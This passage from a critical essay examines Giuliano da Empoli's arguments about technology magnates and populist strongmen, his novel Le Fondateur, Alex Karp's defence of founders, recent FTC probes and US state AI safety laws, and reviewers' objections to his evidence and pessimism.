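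When Prospect suggested that da Empoli's idea of the future resembled J. G. Ballard's fiction, he replied that Ballard was very important for his next book. He paraphrased a line from *Cocaine Nights*, Ballard's novel about bored early retirees on the coast around Marbella, who have decided that life is a long sunny afternoon and that they will spend it napping. Da Empoli's essay explains more fully why politicians gave in to the companies than why everybody else did. The Marbella setting suggests that many people gave in because they find it pleasant to have machines and servants do things for them. That preference might be harder to reverse than politicians' awe.

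The novel's largest addition is Zimmer's private life. Da Empoli told Glorieux that Zimmer can design the instruments that will govern the world but cannot speak to the woman he loves. He wanted readers to fear such men less. "We’re not dealing with gods, we’re dealing with men," he said. The essay's popes of AI and helpless audience in Lisbon had worked against this aim. Tonkin (2026), in *Giuliano da Empoli*, a critical profile, finds da Empoli enthralled by the magnates and thinks he passes this fascination on to his readers. The novel's image of a few men adjusting human experience "as if they were slowly adjusting a dimmer in their living-room", which Tonkin also quotes, is frightening but also domestic and slightly ridiculous.

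Zimmer's shyness would not make a ministry that depends on Panoptik any freer, though it may make him easier to pity. It also suggests a motive for the company's project, since a man who can't manage people might well prefer a world that needs fewer of them. This would be a shallow explanation of real founders, and nothing in the novel is evidence about Thiel.

Desbrières calls the novel learned, gripping and close to a documentary, but the review appeared in the magazine of Fnac, a chain that sells the book. Santeff (2026), in *Giuliano da Empoli*, asks whether anyone can make a novel out of post-humans. Judging by the love story, da Empoli seems to do it by making the post-human fail at something ordinary. Atlantico's *« Le Fondateur » de Giuliano da Empoli* (2026) describes the subject as an almost Faustian pact between the kings of the algorithm and the political world. Both parties to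 a pact can be willing, which is not the case in the story of Montezuma.

### Founders

The novel takes its title from the word "founder", which technology entrepreneurs increasingly use for themselves and which reminds da Empoli of the founding fathers of the United States. He told Glorieux that these men are founding "a new human condition" as well as companies, and that they will have chosen its rules. He sees algorithms replacing human autonomy, including people's mistakes and weaknesses, as central to that condition. He objects to the way he thinks founders see people. In their view, he said, "the human being is always an obstacle", something to get free of as far as possible.

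Most people who call themselves founders probably mean only that they started a company. But the comparison with the founding fathers shows a difference that da Empoli did not mention. The men who drafted the American constitution had to submit it to elected conventions in the states, and they included a procedure for changing it. Users of a platform or an AI model accept its terms by clicking a button, and the company can rewrite them.

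Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, defends founders in *The Technological Republic* (2025), which he wrote with Nicholas Zamiska. Patrikarakos reads the book alongside da Empoli's, casting Karp as the conquistador and da Empoli as the Aztec scribe. Karp argues that countries with the best technology will dominate the rest, and that the West's adversaries will build AI for the battlefield whether or not the West does. He scolds Silicon Valley for making video-sharing apps while its engineers refuse to work with the US military. He thinks they have a duty to defend the country that gave their industry so much freedom and to help it recover a sense of common purpose, and that the public should ask for more in return than free email.

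This is a serious reply to da Empoli's worry about dependence. A government that refuses to buy from Palantir gains no independence if it then loses a war, and few governments can quickly build such software themselves. Karp also doesn't fit da Empoli's picture of magnates who care little for any nation. His idea of national duty would, however, bring more business to companies like his own.

Karp's argument about government is weaker. He says the leaders of the West's adversaries resemble founders, because their fates and fortunes are tied to their countries and they can act like owners. He adds that companies do better under their founders than under consensus, and that committees create nothing lasting. Patrikarakos asks what democratic government is, if not a committee of elected officials. The comparison is also flawed because employees can look for other jobs when a founder's terrible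 mistake bankrupts his company, but citizens cannot leave their country so easily. Karp thinks timid institutions use AI too little. Patrikarakos sums up his approach as seizing the power station instead of the town hall, which is very close to what Curzio Malaparte thought about coups.

### Is the alliance now the US government?

In October 2025, da Empoli told Ara that the alliance of predators "is the US government, at this point". He had some reason to say so. Musk had worked in the administration for part of that year. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had suspended Trump in 2021, had a prominent seat at the inauguration, and Sam Altman attended the state banquet for Trump at Windsor Castle that September.

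A year later, the same government was investigating Altman's company. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force changes to the design of its models.

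A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, and the FTC may never bring a case. The agency is also not clearly independent of the president, who dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The investigation could be ordinary law enforcement or a strongman's government reminding the magnates who is in charge. Either way, the government and these two companies are separate powers, and the government can still compel the companies to answer. In November 2026, after the subpoenas became public, da Empoli still spoke of an alliance between Trump and technology executives.

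His claim fits Palantir best, because its software helps carry out the administration's deportation policy and its chief executive wants the industry to work more closely with the state. The FTC's investigation doesn't test that relationship, since Palantir sells to governments and businesses, not consumers. The claim fitted Musk while he worked in the administration. It fits OpenAI only partly, since Altman has courted Trump but his company is now under investigation. On this evidence, it hardly fits Anthropic.

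## Does he think democracies can still respond, and are his critics right?

Da Empoli has given different answers on whether it is too late to set rules for the technology companies. In *L'heure des prédateurs*, as quoted by Opexnews, he writes that the window for setting up a system of rules was open until yesterday and has now closed. In October 2025, about six months after the book appeared in France, he told Ara that regulation would once have been easy and is much harder now that the predators are part of the US government, but that it is still "doable". He said that technical solutions exist and that politicians could use them if they had the will.

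He has also given mixed answers about how long the predators will last. He told Prospect that his title refers to an hour, not an age or an era, which suggests that their time will pass. But he told Ara that it is a mistake to see Trump's election as a passing event, because "it's an era", and that there will be no return to normal. He may mean that the predators will eventually lose but the old order will not come back.

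### Why the book is so dark

Da Empoli's wish to provoke a reaction explains the book's grim scenes and its tone, which he described to Ara as "almost somewhat hopeless", but not the sentence about the window, which is a claim about what governments can still do. If he wrote that sentence only to alarm people, readers cannot tell which of his other unqualified statements he wrote for the same reason.

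His two positions are easier to reconcile if democracies have missed only the easiest chance to regulate the companies. A decade ago the companies were smaller, had fewer friends in the White House and, according to some who worked for them, expected governments to regulate them. Regulating them now would be harder but may still be possible. He told Ara roughly this, and it is a more modest claim than the one in the book.

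The book's gloom could also backfire. Da Empoli argues that predators win by stunning the public, and the book could help them by convincing readers that nothing can be done.

### Walls and printing presses

Da Empoli is hopeful first because Renaissance engineers eventually built walls that withstood artillery. He sees no reason why democracies could not similarly adapt digital technology and AI to their own needs.

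The new walls were low and thick, often with earth packed behind the brick, and had projecting bastions from which defenders could fire along the face of the wall. They worked, but they were slow to build and very expensive. The republic of Siena began building many of them in the early 1550s, ran short of money and labour, and surrendered in 1555 with much of the work unfinished. Florence had already lost its republic a generation earlier. Venice, which was rich, survived. The calmer decades that followed owed much to Spain, which by then controlled both Milan and Naples. The engineers restored the balance between attack and defence, but too late for several of the small republics that da Empoli compares to today's democracies, so his example is a better argument for acting quickly than for being hopeful.

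His second reason is that printing affected different societies in different ways. He told Ara that people should stop thinking of a technology as a single thing, with one set of rules, that they must accept or reject. The history supports him, because laws and institutions clearly made a difference to how printing was used. Chinese printers had been at work for centuries before Gutenberg, and many of their customers were studying for the state's examinations. In Germany, Martin Luther's supporters used cheap pamphlets to attack the Church. The Ottoman sultans did not license a press for books in Turkish until the 1720s.

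But nobody in sixteenth-century Europe chose the Reformation and the religious wars that came with it, so the example is better evidence that outcomes vary than that societies can choose them. A German town could also buy a press and run it without permission from its inventor, whereas a country that wants to use the most capable AI models usually has to rent them from companies that keep them on their own computers. Models that anyone can download are closer to the printing press, but da Empoli did not mention them.

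### A coalition with Canada

His third hope, he told Ara, is that a coalition of countries, from Europe to Canada and Brazil, could adopt AI in a way that preserves democratic procedures and public debate. He had just met Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister, and praised him for openly opposing the big technology companies and for seeing that the issue is power as well as business.

By November 2026 he was also praising Canada. He told Glorieux that Europe had responded to Trump with humiliation, whereas Canadian leaders had pushed back even though their country depends economically on the United States. In his view, anyone who doesn't begin with courage has already lost.

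Canada has been less brave about technology than about tariffs. France, Italy and Spain each tax certain revenues of large digital companies at three per cent. Canada scrapped its own digital services tax to help its trade negotiations with the United States, according to the Canadian Shield Institute's *What Canada Can Learn From Europe on Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The talks collapsed anyway, as Geist recounts in *Elbows Up With Europe Too* (2026). This weakens da Empoli's example but supports his argument, because Canada's concession, like Montezuma's gifts, failed to prevent a conflict.

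Canada has since turned towards Europe. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, addressed the European Parliament in September 2026, and the two sides have been negotiating a digital trade agreement. This is the closest thing so far to da Empoli's coalition. Geist, a Canadian law professor, doubts that the agreement will give Canada more control. The EU has exported its regulatory standards for decades, and he expects Canada to exchange one source of pressure for another. Da Empoli could reply that European rules at least come from elected governments and a parliament, although Canadians do not vote for either.

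The partners also want somewhat different things. The Canadian Shield Institute notes that the EU defines digital sovereignty as the ability to act without undue reliance on outsiders, while Canada acknowledges in its definition that full autonomy is impossible. Da Empoli has not said which definition he has in mind, what the technical solutions are, which decisions the coalition would reserve for people, who would build its AI models, or how it would respond if Washington retaliated with tariffs.

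### The grain of sand

Da Empoli told Ara that the press should break the hypnosis in which Trump and the technology companies hold the public. He used the Italian expression *granello di sabbia*, the grain of sand that jams a machine. He thinks reporters should hold the new centres of power to account as well as governments, and resist the temptation to make money from each new shock. He also thinks art and literature might help, and his remark in Montreal that we face men and not gods describes what he hoped to do with *Le Fondateur*.

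Da Empoli admits that the press is weak compared with the predators. It also struggles to do what he asks, because a president's startling announcement is news, and an editor who ignores it will lose readers to one who doesn't. Slower reporting on the companies seems more promising, especially when insiders will talk.

### Laws passed since the window closed

Legislators have tested his claim about the window. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, the year before the book came out, and three American states have since passed laws regulating the companies that build the most powerful models.

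California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed a few weeks before the Ara interview, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage severe risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

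So there was still time to regulate AI. California's legislature regulated AI companies even though most of the leading American ones are based there. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, as one would expect from da Empoli's theory of an alliance. New York's governor still signed the state's own AI law, the RAISE Act, later that month.

The opportunity to regulate AI had perhaps shrunk, though. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. The law he signed a year later relies mainly on disclosure.

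Disclosure reduces opacity, but mostly about the company's conduct rather than the machine's decisions. Outsiders can learn how a developer says it tests for catastrophic risks, and an auditor can check whether it does so. But if a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, she can't find out why from the disclosure or the audit.

These laws do even less about who holds power. The developer writes its own framework, and although it must publish that framework and report accidents, it still decides whether to release a model. For the smallest company that New York's law covers, a fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Still, incident reports may give legislators the evidence they need for stronger laws. The protection for employees could matter most, since da Empoli's case against the companies relies partly on someone who worked for one.

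### Anecdotes and boasts

Several reviewers who enjoyed the book complain that it proves little. Bennett (2026), in *Preying on others*, a review for the Socialist Standard, finds interesting observations but few conclusions. James Ball, in The Spectator's *The new power players running the world* (2025), writes that da Empoli does not present evidence for his thesis, let alone prove it, and that the book is meant to provoke thought.

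The chapter on Saudi Arabia is a good test of this complaint. In November 2017, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman locked up some 300 of the kingdom's most powerful men in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. Interrogators questioned them for days, and some of the men lost billions of dollars. Da Empoli compares the episode to Senigallia, where Cesare Borgia lured his rebellious captains to a meeting in 1502 and had them killed. Liberties questions why he had to visit the hotel to make this comparison, and notes that he seems about to meet the prince but never describes a meeting. Bennett thinks the prince may be "a bit of a special case". This objection is more damaging, because Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy with no independent courts that could have stopped the prince. His success is therefore weak evidence of what a strongman can do in a country that has such courts.

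Da Empoli's best defence is that he offers a different kind of knowledge. In *Giuliano da Empoli, la revanche du Florentin (2/2) Italien vs Prédateurs*, Gastineau (2026) reports that Filippo Sensi, Renzi's former spokesman, remembers him as the "fly on the wall" who said nothing in meetings but noticed details the minister could not see. Such a witness is useful on how powerful people behave but less so on how much power they have, because people in those rooms tend to exaggerate it.

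Ball's example is Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that boasted it could swing elections by aiming messages at individual voters. Ball investigated the company and concluded that it was a small-time player with virtually no role in the Brexit vote or Trump's 2016 victory. He says da Empoli believes its boasts, partly because they suit da Empoli's story. Ball suggests that the details may not matter here, which is too generous. Da Empoli wants people to stop treating technologists as gods, so he especially should doubt their advertising. The mistake weakens the passages in which he treats campaign databases as a source of irresistible power, but it doesn't undermine his explanation of chaos, which depends on how platforms rank posts rather than on how well a consultant can target voters.

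### Should anyone be afraid?

Nevil Gibson, who reviewed the book for NBR, a New Zealand business publication, does not share da Empoli's fear that the predators have made the future harder to predict. He says little about why, but he begins his review with the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, awarded for research on growth and what Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction. On that view, economies grow fastest when new firms often enter and old ones often fail, so a good deal of disruption is healthy.

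Da Empoli can accept all this about firms. Creative destruction works when newcomers can challenge incumbents, which requires courts, enforceable contracts and competition law. He says the predators want to remove these limits, among others. Gibson's optimism is reasonable as long as those limits survive.

Tonkin is harsher. UnHerd published his profile of da Empoli in November 2026 under a headline calling him centrism's "false prophet" and a line saying that his foes are in rapid retreat. A caption adds that warnings of a "tech-led authoritarian apocalypse" can sell well. Gastineau puts sales at 366,000 copies in France alone, which supports the caption's point but doesn't make the warnings false.

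The charge that his foes are retreating is more serious, though it applies better to politicians than to companies. Voters can remove a strongman at an election, but software that a border agency has built its procedures around is harder to remove, and a new government may renew the contract. Da Empoli could also reply that he wrote the book to provoke resistance and succeeded, but that would let him be right whatever happens, and he has not said what would show that he was wrong.

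Tonkin complains that the magnates enthral da Empoli. Da Empoli told Ara that anyone who has read the book can see he doesn't sympathise with them, but that merely denouncing the predators is useless. If they are stupid and crazy, he asked, what does that make the people they have beaten? He would rather understand how they think. This is a good answer, though he sometimes accepts their view of their own importance along with their logic.

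### The old elites

Liberties makes the most hostile criticism, calling da Empoli an "intellectual-for-hire for Europe’s political elites". It complains that Europe appears in the book almost only as a setting, so that European readers can blame Americans, Russians and Saudis for their troubles. It also describes him interviewing the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, about rearmament in January 2026 at Sciences Po, the Paris university where he teaches. A student, not da Empoli, asked how buying American fighter jets would make Europe more independent.

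Da Empoli does not flatter the old elites, however, and compares them to the hesitant Aztecs. Ikenberry (2026), in *Foreign Affairs*, notes that the book portrays the defenders of the postwar order, including Joe Biden, as increasingly ineffective. In *Silicon Valley strongmen want to lead the West*, Patrikarakos (2025) interprets da Empoli as implicitly conceding that the old order failed. He portrays Biden as a "tired old grandfather" whose foreign policy has become "a pile of rubble". According to the Irish Times, he also shows moderate leaders being charmed by technology companies.

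Liberties is still right that da Empoli blames the moderates for being timid and dazzled, but hardly for what they believed. Gastineau describes da Empoli's think tank, Volta, as part of an international network of politicians and advisers who hoped to modernise the left in the manner of Tony Blair, by making it more moderate, more open to markets and readier to deregulate. People with those convictions already thought that leaving technology companies alone was good policy, and did not need a magnate's private jet to persuade them. Da Empoli's story of awe and humiliation leaves this out, although it is the part in which his own side had the most choice.

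Gastineau also sees some of the predators' speed in Renzi. Giovanni Orsina, an Italian political scientist, told him that Renzi tried to get ahead of the populists by acting first and borrowing some of their rhetoric, and was in many ways a populist himself. In 2016 Renzi staked his career on a constitutional reform that, in Gastineau's account, would have increased his power. But he put the reform to a referendum and resigned when he lost, which a Borgian would not have done.
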